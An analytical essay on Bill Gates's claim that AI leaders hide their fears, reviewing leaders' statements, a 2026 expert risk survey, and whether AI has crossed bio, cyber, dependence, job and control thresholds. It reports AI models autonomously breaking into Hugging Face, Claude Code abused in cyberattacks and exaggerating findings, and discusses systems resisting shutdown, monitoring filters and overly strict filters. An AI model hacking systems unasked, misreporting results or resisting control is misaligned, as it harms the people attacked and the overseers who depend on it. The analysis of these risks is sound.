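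Governments could change the outcome by penalizing labs that race. A penalty of more than 1 point per lab would turn the dilemma back into an assurance game, and one of more than 2 points would make slowing the better choice whatever the rival did. This fits Gates's view that government intervention is one way out of the standoff.

Because of the word "maybe", his quotation could fit either the assurance game or the prisoner's dilemma. It sounds like the assurance game, since in the prisoner's dilemma a lab would race even if every other lab slowed. But a leader in a prisoner's dilemma could honestly say the same thing and mean an agreement that binds everyone, because each lab still does better if all slow (4) than if all race (2).

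The real payoffs are probably closer to the prisoner's dilemma than the first table suggests. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. Anthropic's computing contracts also make any slowdown expensive. If those costs cut the value of slowing together from 4 to 3, racing would again be at least as good as slowing in every case. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone, although at the end of November Amodei announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

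Trust is even harder with more than two labs. Suppose a lab has four rivals, any one of which could spoil a slowdown by racing. If each is 90 per cent likely to slow, and they decide independently, the chance that all four slow is about 66 per cent, just below the two-thirds that the assurance game requires. Gates made a similar point in 2023, when he still opposed a pause. He told ABC News that if only "the good guys" stopped, "you're probably hurting yourself," as Good Morning America recalled.

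### Other reasons for saying little

Leaders may think that the benefits outweigh the risks. A surgeon can be very worried about a dangerous operation and still recommend it, and may not spend the consultation on the ways it could go wrong. Amodei has written one essay about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and peace, and another about its dangers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls the transition "both turbulent and inevitable." Anyone who believes it is inevitable will see little point in trying to stop it and will focus on who builds the technology and how. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in August that the best protection against AI's risks is to give as many people as possible access to it, according to Gizmodo's *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI*. Gates, by contrast, told Axios that "on the current course and speed" there was a very high chance that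 AI would do more harm than good.

Leaders may also fear that frank talk would cause panic or lead to bad laws. After Coxon resigned, the alarm spread well beyond people who follow AI. A journalist at Fortune (2026) described a friend, an arts reporter, asking in a group chat what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". A leader might reasonably doubt that such alarm would lead to good policy. Mowshowitz accuses Amodei of something like this caution in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, summing up Amodei's message as a warning that AI might kill everyone, combined with advice not to "speak that too plainly". Fear of regulation in general is a weaker explanation, at least for some leaders, because Gizmodo lists Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, among supporters of a global body to oversee AI development. They could still fear particular laws, or prefer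 a distant global body to a nearby national one.

The most cynical explanation is that warnings are marketing. Saying that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful, and a company that also promises to be careful can look like the safest supplier. The State of AI, a little-known outlet, argues that Anthropic has long been able to talk about existential risk with little sacrifice, and that doing so has helped set it apart from competitors. Even a real safety concern can be convenient. Altman said in September that "given everything happening with safety" it would be ill-advised to go public in 2026, and by December OpenAI was struggling to attract investors. Garfinkle wondered whether leaders find it easier to discuss a future apocalypse than the problems AI is causing now.

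The marketing theory explains why leaders would speak, but Gates complains that they don't. If warnings sell, an executive has no commercial reason to tell a colleague to stop. Both could be true if different warnings have different effects. Saying that a company's technology may soon be smarter than any human flatters the company, and a customer might pay more after hearing it, but admitting that its model broke into someone else's computers last month is unflattering. Anthropic may also profit from a reputation for caution that would do little for a rival, since customers who want a careful lab already have one.

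### What evidence would separate these explanations?

Internal messages would be the most direct evidence of why AI leaders keep quiet. If executives tell one another that speaking out is bad for fundraising, some of them have probably written it down, and a lawsuit or congressional inquiry could make those messages public. The messages might instead show that executives were worried about public panic or a clumsy law.

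Knowing what leaders tell governments in confidence would also help show why they keep their worries from the public. A leader who fears causing panic has no reason to hide the details from officials who can keep a secret, but one who is protecting a fundraising round has some reason to, because officials could delay a product or restrict its sale.

If leaders keep quiet because they need to raise money, they should speak more openly once they no longer need it. What people say after leaving the industry and selling their shares would be a better test of this than Anthropic's IPO, because Anthropic's executives still own shares and the company still has enormous bills to pay. If the people who left describe the danger much as they did before, money probably wasn't what held them back.

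The explanation that no leader wants to slow down first needs a different test. Governments could make a credible offer of a slowdown that covers every major lab, with inspections and penalties, and see who accepts. Leaders who were only waiting for the others should sign. Those who think the benefits justify the pace should refuse and give that reason. Leaders who use warnings as advertising would probably praise the idea and then find fault with every draft.

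## Are AI leaders' fears really private?

Gates claims that AI leaders are worried and that they don't say so publicly. Outsiders can check only the second part, by looking at the interviews leaders give, the essays they publish and the open letters they sign. Leaving Musk aside, seven leaders matter most. Five have already appeared: Altman, Amodei, Nadella, Zuckerberg and Hassabis, who was still running Google DeepMind in June 2026. The other two are Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on AI, and Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia.

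In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Four of the seven leaders signed it (Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman), while Nadella, Zuckerberg and Huang did not.

Gates signed too, in a year when he was still playing such fears down, so a signature is weak evidence of how frightened someone is. The sentence committed nobody to anything. But newspapers around the world reported it, so those four could hardly have been hiding the idea that AI might kill everyone after that.

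### What did they do together in June 2026?

On 4 June 2026 the same four signed a second public letter, along with Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a conservative-leaning think tank, organised it with the Institute for Progress. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) gives the text and the full list of signatories.

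The letter is about DNA made to order. Scientists have known for more than two decades how to rebuild some viruses from strands of DNA, but anyone who wants to do so must first get the strands. The signatories asked Congress to make sellers check each order for dangerous sequences and confirm that the customer is legitimate. The makers of DNA-printing machines would have to do the same. Sellers would also keep records so that investigators could trace a weapon assembled from pieces that each looked harmless.

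Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* that a bill to require such screening was already before the Senate. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced it in February. An FAI fellow told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the idea was "noncontroversial".

The letter seems to be limited evidence of fear. The signatories called the evidence on present-day biological threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote only of a "real possibility" that AI will erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. They also wrote that supporting screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. This may be why Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who argues that AI is a normal technology, could sign the same letter as Amodei.

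The AI chiefs were also asking Congress to regulate an industry other than their own. In the letter, they didn't request limits on the models that might help design a pathogen, and DNA companies would pay for the screening. Several leaders of those companies also signed. Many of the largest already screen their orders voluntarily, so a legal requirement would mainly burden competitors that don't.

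Nadella, Zuckerberg and Huang are not on the list, but that is weak evidence that they are indifferent, because the organisers haven't published whom they asked. Suleyman and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, signed from Microsoft, and Wang signed from Meta. No signatory lists Nvidia or xAI as an employer.

### What did Axios hear in private?

Seven weeks later, Axios published *AI titans' biggest private fear*, which reported that AI leaders share a fear of a deadly pathogen. The article does not name anyone who gave that answer, quote any replies, or say how many leaders the reporters asked or when. The phrase "killer pathogen" is the reporters' own.

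Axios also cited the June letter as an example of leaders saying much the same in public. In that letter, five of the leaders wrote to Congress about something close to their "biggest private fear" before Axios reported it.

The remaining difference is in tone. In Axios's account, the leaders answer without hesitation, whereas the letter is full of qualifications. If Gates is right, we would expect that difference, but ordinary drafting would also produce it. A text that has to satisfy more than a hundred signatories, including virologists, former defence officials and AI sceptics, will be milder than a casual remark on any subject. Without the leaders' actual words, nobody can measure how much milder the letter is.

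### What did the 272 researchers estimate?

Axios cited a survey by researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech as evidence that experts "aren't hedging". According to Axios, the survey put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 12 per cent from AI's dangerous capabilities and "another 12%" from AI-enabled weapons.

The figures are real, but they mean something narrower. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds. The researchers divided the dangers of AI into 24 risks, and each expert rated only the ones they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

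For each risk, the experts estimated the likelihood of each level of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy or privacy. The experts made their estimates twice, first assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and then assuming that both would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

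| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Chance with practical mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are averages of the experts' estimates, and they are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks without mitigation runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent. Without mitigation, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With mitigation, five risks stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 stayed at 5 per cent or more.

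Adding the two figures together, as Axios's "another 12%" suggests, would be a mistake. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what AI systems can do, such as deceive people, hack or design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or the system's own aims. An AI that helped someone make a bioweapon would plausibly belong in both. Saeri and colleagues also say they did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

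They also didn't estimate the chance of a pandemic made with AI. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe on their scale. Axios didn't mention environmental harm, which scored 12 per cent with mitigation, the same as weapons.

The experts may also be more worried than most. They study AI risk, many probably volunteered because it troubles them, and specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, though for an event that kills 800 million people rather than one million. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief, which shouldn't be read as measured frequencies.

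The survey is nearly irrelevant as evidence about AI leaders, because it covered academics, officials, campaigners and people in industry, and gives no separate results for company bosses. It does show that people who study these risks aren't keeping quiet about them. The individual ratings are anonymous, but more than a hundred of the experts agreed to be named as co-authors of a paper that calls the risks intolerable by the usual standards.

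### Dario Amodei

Amodei is the clearest exception to the claim that AI leaders keep their fears private, and Gates himself called him the most open about the downsides. In January 2026 Amodei published the 19,000-word essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Semafor summarised the main dangers it describes as AI systems seizing power, autocratic states using AI for repression, and individuals making bioweapons. Amodei rejected "doomerism", which he thought often sounded like religion or science fiction, but he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than in 2023 (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

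Amodei followed it with proposals. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*, Amodei told ABC News in June that the government should have a narrow power to block the release of unsafe AI. By the time Gates complained of silence in August, Amodei had been warning the public for months and had asked for a law that would bind his own company.

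In September Amodei went further and published an essay calling for AI development to slow down. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger quoted a line from the essay saying that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Amodei apparently said much the same when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, so fundraising did not stop him from speaking publicly, even if it stopped others.

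The sequel, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", appeared on 30 November, less than two weeks after the listing. In it, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security "than we had at that time", so it moved the start from November to January. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend, and the security work was mainly meant to stop anyone from stealing the model's parameters.

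Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks very substantial because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei presented this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves without human guidance. He wants such a limit in law, along with risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators who work inside the labs, and some means of pacing the whole industry.

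This is one of the hardest public statements by AI leaders in 2026 to dismiss as talk, because in it Anthropic admits a shortcoming in its own precautions, and the company loses time in a race as a result. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer.

Even so, Amodei may be more reassuring in print than his critics think he should be. He called a halt to AI "infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to take that position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier models to show other companies how to do it responsibly. If Mowshowitz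 is right, a weak form of the private-fear claim could apply even to the industry's most outspoken leader. But Mowshowitz is inferring this from Anthropic's strategy, not from any private remark by Amodei.

### Sam Altman

Altman's warnings about AI have been inconsistent. In early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he suggested to the Senate that a new agency should license powerful AI, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing such systems would be disastrous for America's lead.

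Altman was still discussing his fears publicly two months later. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, he told an audience of bankers about three things that scared him. A hostile person or country might get superintelligence first and use it to design a bioweapon or bring down a power grid. People might lose control of a system that resists being switched off. Society might also come to rely on AI so heavily that it hands over its decisions without anyone intending it.

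OpenAI's actions in 2026 give some support to his words. By the day after Gates's essay appeared, ABC News had reported that the company had paused some AI training after an autonomous cyberattack, according to a headline linked from Hutchinson's article. The pause was less voluntary than Anthropic's delay because it followed an attack. In November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits on AI development across the industry, and Altman wrote that the proposal was the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. A spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements might slow the company's releases.

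Altman does voice his fears publicly, though he is less consistent than Amodei. In 2025 he resisted a rule that would have imposed requirements on OpenAI before each release, and his frankest warnings that year were about systems that did not yet exist.

### Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman

In January 2026, Hassabis publicly expressed a view close to the one Gates says he hears in private. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said he would prefer AI to develop somewhat more slowly so that society could get it right. When a Bloomberg interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in, he said he thought he would. Seven months later, Gates told GeekWire that most people he talks to would slow down "if everybody else" did.

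Hassabis's only actions on this wish were signing the June letter and supporting the idea of a global body to oversee AI. Google DeepMind kept releasing frontier models under his leadership. But his answer depended on others stopping too, so he didn't contradict himself by continuing when nobody else had stopped.

In November 2025 Suleyman announced a new team at Microsoft to build what he called humanist superintelligence, meaning very capable AI that stays under human control and serves people. The next month he spoke publicly and explicitly about loss of control, telling Bloomberg that Microsoft would not go on developing a system that might run away from its makers. That promise has yet to be tested, and he gave no measurable threshold at which the company would have to stop. Gates found much the same defect in the US government's testing scheme.

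Neither man sounds frightened in public. They describe AI as a huge opportunity with serious risks, and tend to bring up the risks when asked. If they speak more bluntly in private, they would fit Axios's description of leaders who say the same things publicly in "more careful ways".

### Satya Nadella, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang

Nadella mostly describes AI's dangers as practical problems that institutions will catch. In February 2025 he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that runaway growth in AI's abilities might be a real problem, but that the courts would intervene first. He argued that no society will let a person escape blame by saying an AI did it, so companies won't be able to deploy systems they can't control. At Davos in January 2026 he raised a different worry, that the industry would lose the public's permission to use so much energy unless AI visibly benefited people.

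Nadella's argument about courts has an obvious gap. Legal liability deters a company from releasing a system it knows to be out of control, but it helps less when the company is mistaken about what it has built, or when the system does its damage before release. Still, there is no sign that Nadella is hiding a more pessimistic view, and he may believe the reason he has given for being calm.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a memo promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He also wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released as open-weight. By August 2026 he was arguing for the widest possible access. There is a safety argument for this, since wide access would stop any one company or government from monopolising the technology. But it would do little to stop one person with a capable model from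 releasing a pathogen, however many others had the same model. Meta's clearest public acknowledgement of that danger in 2026 came when Wang signed the June letter.

Huang is the only one of the seven who plainly dismisses the alarm. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He accused Amodei of thinking AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Anthropic denied. In January 2026 he complained on a podcast that respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world. Ten months later, despite his disagreement with Amodei, Nvidia was among the companies that bought Anthropic's shares.

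If "everybody but Elon" includes Huang, he must be saying in public nearly the opposite of what he thinks. That would be a more serious accusation than saying he had kept quiet, and Gates has offered nothing to support it. Gates may not have been thinking of Huang, whose company is better known for selling chips to the AI labs than for its own models.

### Do insiders confirm the gap?

The best independent testimony about what people at AI companies say privately came three months after Gates's interviews. Mills reported on 24 November that more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI had described growing alarm at the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

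This confirms part of what Gates said, at least if he meant "people who understand how good this stuff is", as he put it to The New York Times. There is a good deal more worry inside the labs than their product announcements suggest.

But Gates's claim that AI leaders hide their worries conflicts with the accounts of some employees, who think executives don't worry enough. Several told Mills that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. Others feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

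Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose an executive puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5 per cent. Gates would reasonably call that person very worried, since few people would board a plane with a 5 per cent chance of crashing. But an engineer at the same company who puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 per cent might reasonably think the executive complacent. Executives may also tell someone like Gates things in private that they wouldn't tell an employee who might resign and repeat them.

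The employees' testimony has its own weaknesses. The sources are anonymous, and being "familiar with the internal debates" doesn't necessarily mean they took part in them. The two companies employ thousands of people, and the most alarmed have the most reason to call a reporter. But neither company told Axios that all was well. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

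### The November dispute about handing decisions to AI

A day after that report, Axios published another, but the private views in it were hopeful. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), some people inside Anthropic believed that a sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions from humans.

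Rivals objected in public. Wang warned against a "handover" of society and Altman against a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should not trade away self-determination for efficiency or security. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject. Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) reported that he also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. Suleyman took Amodei's side, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026).

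By late November, four AI leaders were arguing in public about how much control people should keep. Each had something to gain from looking like the one who would keep humans in charge, and a warning about losing control works well as a criticism of a competitor, so it would be rash to assume they were being candid about their fears.

Gates implies that AI leaders are more pessimistic in private than in public. Some people in the industry apparently have private hopes that would alarm the public more than their fears would, and they too have reason to keep quiet.

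### Where does the claim hold?

Whether AI leaders' fears are private depends partly on the date, because the leaders became more vocal soon after Gates spoke. The NPR headline on the interview by Detrow and colleagues suggests this. On 16 September, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split over calls for a coordinated slowdown and noted that concerns about AI evading human control had intensified within days. Amodei published his first essay on pacing that month, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. It is unclear whether Gates contributed to the change, but his description of the industry was soon out of date.

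The claim that AI leaders' fears are private was already wrong about Amodei in August, and mostly wrong about Altman, who had described his fears on a public stage a year earlier. But Altman was also resisting the kind of rule that those fears might seem to call for.

Hassabis, Suleyman and Wang fit a milder version of the claim, in which leaders acknowledge serious danger in public but speak more bluntly about it in private. The evidence that these three do so comes from Gates, who named none of them, and from Axios, which quoted none of them. Hassabis's answer about a pause suggests that the difference may not be large.

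Huang publicly dismisses the danger. Nadella and Zuckerberg don't go that far, but treat it as something that courts, markets or wide access will keep in check. Gates has not named any of the three as secretly frightened, and nobody else has reported that they are. If they are, he has revealed something important about them.

The claim is more plausible if it means that the leaders kept quiet about their own companies. Before September 2026, most of their public warnings concerned the industry in general, future systems, or what criminals might do with synthetic DNA. They seldom said that their own current models were advancing faster than their precautions. That is close to Gates's complaint about danger thresholds. Amodei has since admitted something similar about Anthropic and delayed a model because of it.

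## Which dangers did Gates say were already here, and was he right?

GeekWire's article on Gates listed five danger thresholds: making it easier to build a biological weapon, making it easier to launch a cyberattack, building machines that people come to depend on emotionally, wiping out large numbers of jobs, and losing control of the technology. The list is in the reporter's words. GeekWire quoted Gates as saying, "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," which is a weaker claim than saying AI has already crossed them.

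He later became more definite about two of the five. In August he told Axios that the risks involving cybersecurity, biology, relationships and control of AI were "all like flashing either yellow or red." A month later he told Ezra Klein, "We crossed the cyber threshold and we crossed the bio threshold early this year," according to *Bill Gates tells Ezra Klein AI crossed bio and cyber thresholds* (Constantin, 2026). In November he told a CBS podcast that AI was certainly more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to *盖茨再“吹哨”*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体.

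### Who had promised to stop?

AI companies' written promises support what Gates said about weapons, cyberattacks and control. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, released that December, covered hacking, biological and other weapons, persuasion, and models acting on their own. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its most severe risks below limits they would set themselves.

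All of these promises let a company continue once it had added safeguards, so crossing a threshold didn't break them. Anthropic had committed to pausing even if its rivals did not, but it dropped that commitment when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, by which time the models were much stronger.

None of these documents made emotional dependence or job losses a reason to stop.

### Biological weapons

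In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI began to act, as a precaution, as if this threshold had been crossed. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training make such a weapon. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company had shown that a beginner could do it, but both decisions came months before the date Gates gave Klein, "early this year."

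The models do very well on written tests. In April 2025 researchers at SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists got about 22 per cent right within their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model got about 44 per cent.

The laboratory results are much less clear. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, against nearly 7 per cent of the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical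 task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered the beginners somewhat or helped them a lot.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and the best models have improved a lot since. It also tested beginners, while Gates was talking about small groups, which could include trained biologists. He told Klein that such groups can now design a new pathogen, which used to take a nation state. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, argued in an interview with Wiblin that people who manage these risks have worried too much about novices, and that the real danger comes from mid-tier actors.

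There is some evidence that experts can do new things with AI. In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They built about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked, so experts can already design a working virus with AI. This is still a long way from terrorism, because these viruses can't infect people and the team had a professional laboratory and years of training.

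Gates has claimed much more than this. In the essay he described a future danger, writing that AI "will also make it easier to design a deadly new disease", as Pringle quoted him. By the end of September he had told NBC's *Meet the Press* that AI was "certainly powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths". He also told Klein that its ability to help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions "exists today", Osmonbekov reported. To kill on that scale, a group would have to design a pathogen, produce it, confirm that it works and spread it. Most of the public evidence is about design and advice. Gates has cited no test of the whole process, and no responsible researcher could run one.

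### Monitoring every model that can design molecules

Gates wants to require monitoring of any model that can design new molecules. He told The New York Times that he would happily debate anyone who opposed mandatory reviews of such systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He called the idea "kind of like common sense" in an interview with GeekWire and complained that nobody had made a specific proposal. He also said on *Meet the Press* that developers should keep records that let the authorities see how people use their models.

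This is fairly easy to picture when a model runs on its developer's computers. Every request passes through the company, which can use a second program to check the request and the answer, block anything dangerous and keep a record. The leading labs already do some of this.

Dangerous requests are hard to filter out because they are extremely rare and look like legitimate research. Suppose, as an illustration, that one request in a million is malicious, and that a monitor catches 99 per cent of those while wrongly flagging one harmless request in a thousand. Out of a billion requests, it would catch 990 of the 1,000 malicious ones but also flag about a million harmless ones, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. Gates has noticed this problem. He told Klein that Anthropic had set the filters on its Mythos and Fable models too high, so that people who ask about cancer end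 up with a weaker model.

A regulator would also have to decide how capable a model must be before the rule applies, because drug companies and universities use many specialised programs that design molecules, and most of these would be no help to a terrorist. Gates faults the US government for naming no threshold in its own testing scheme, but he hasn't proposed one for this rule either.

Open-weight models are a harder obstacle, because users can delete the monitoring that comes with them. Gates accepts this, and told Klein that these models could stay free and customisable but should have to run on platforms where governments can check that the safeguards are still there. On the podcast *Decoder* in October, he argued for concentrating on the services that host and distribute models, according to 虎嗅网's *比尔·盖茨最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview.

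That could work for the largest models, which need expensive computers that few people own. It wouldn't affect a group with its own hardware, a copy that someone downloaded before the law took effect, or a country that declined to take part. An American law alone wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so it would leave out much of what it was meant to cover.

Restricting open models would also limit the tools defenders can use. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and its staff used open-source models to investigate. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued afterwards that AI safety depends on "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere."

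The DNA screening that AI leaders asked Congress for in June doesn't have this weakness, because it would apply no matter which model a terrorist had used.

### Cyberattacks

In February 2026, OpenAI rated a model "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework for the first time. In April, as Osmonbekov recalled, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because it could launch cyberattacks. Both dates fit Gates's "early this year." According to Constantin, Gates's evidence was that the latest models find security bugs in code that people had been checking for more than 20 years.

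Criminals and spies had started using AI earlier. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. This account comes from the company whose product was abused, and it also reported that Claude's findings were sometimes exaggerated.

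In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but was less sure how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice. A month later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, which made it hard to argue that the danger existed only in tests.

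Gates also said people could use today's systems to shut down economies, but none of these cases came close to that. Defenders have the same tools, and a company that finds a flaw first can fix it. Gates's warning that attackers are outpacing defenders is still plausible for hospitals or water companies that run old software and have few security staff. It is much less plausible for a large bank.

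### Emotional dependence

OpenAI raised the danger of emotional reliance in August 2024, in the safety report for its GPT-4o model. It noted that some testers had used language that suggested they were forming a bond with the model. But it listed this as a subject for further study and set no level at which it would stop. Gates therefore overstated things when he described this as a point where the industry had said it would think hard.

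Gates's claim is modest. He told CNN that models can now cause "psychosocial risk", as Slashdot quoted him, and wrote in the essay that AI companions could become highly addictive.

The best experiment so far came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in March 2025. The researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, randomly assigning each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, practical or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Since participants chose how much to use it, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot.

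In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. The estimate depends on how OpenAI distinguished attachment from ordinary friendliness.

Gates worries most about young people, but the evidence about them is thinner. Common Sense Media, a charity that studies children's use of technology, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in 2025 and found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion, though trying one doesn't mean depending on it. Gates fears that a generation will grow up with weaker social skills, which nobody can measure until that generation has grown up.

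### Jobs

The pause letter that Musk signed in March 2023 comes closest to setting a point at which job losses would justify stopping AI development. Its signatories asked, "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" Most heads of the leading labs did not sign it. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, but he didn't say that Anthropic would stop if that happened.

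Gates writes in his essay that office jobs are "already being hit modestly" (Gates), and he told Klein that AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed. Job loss is the one threshold where GeekWire's list makes him sound more alarmed about the present than he is, because he doesn't claim that the large losses have happened.

The decline he describes among young workers matches the findings of a study that Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues published in August 2025. They used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers. After generative AI spread, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as programming and customer service, fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The study compared workers within the same firms, so a bad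 year at particular companies can't easily explain the result. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might still account for part of it, if firms responded by cutting junior staff first.

Other researchers found very little effect on jobs. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours, and ruled out average effects on either larger than about 1 per cent two years after ChatGPT appeared. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale reported that the mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than it had after earlier technologies arrived.

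These findings can all be true, because a sharp fall in hiring of young programmers would barely show up in national averages. They all predate the coding agents that shocked Gates in 2026. If those agents are putting large numbers of people out of work, studies like these would show it only after a delay.

### Why did Gates stop thinking of loss of control as distant?

Gates told GeekWire that he used to see loss of control as something to worry about "many years from now", but was no longer convinced it was that far off. He seems to have changed his mind recently, since in January 2026 he still named misuse by bad actors and disruption of the job market as the two main risks (Fortune, 2026).

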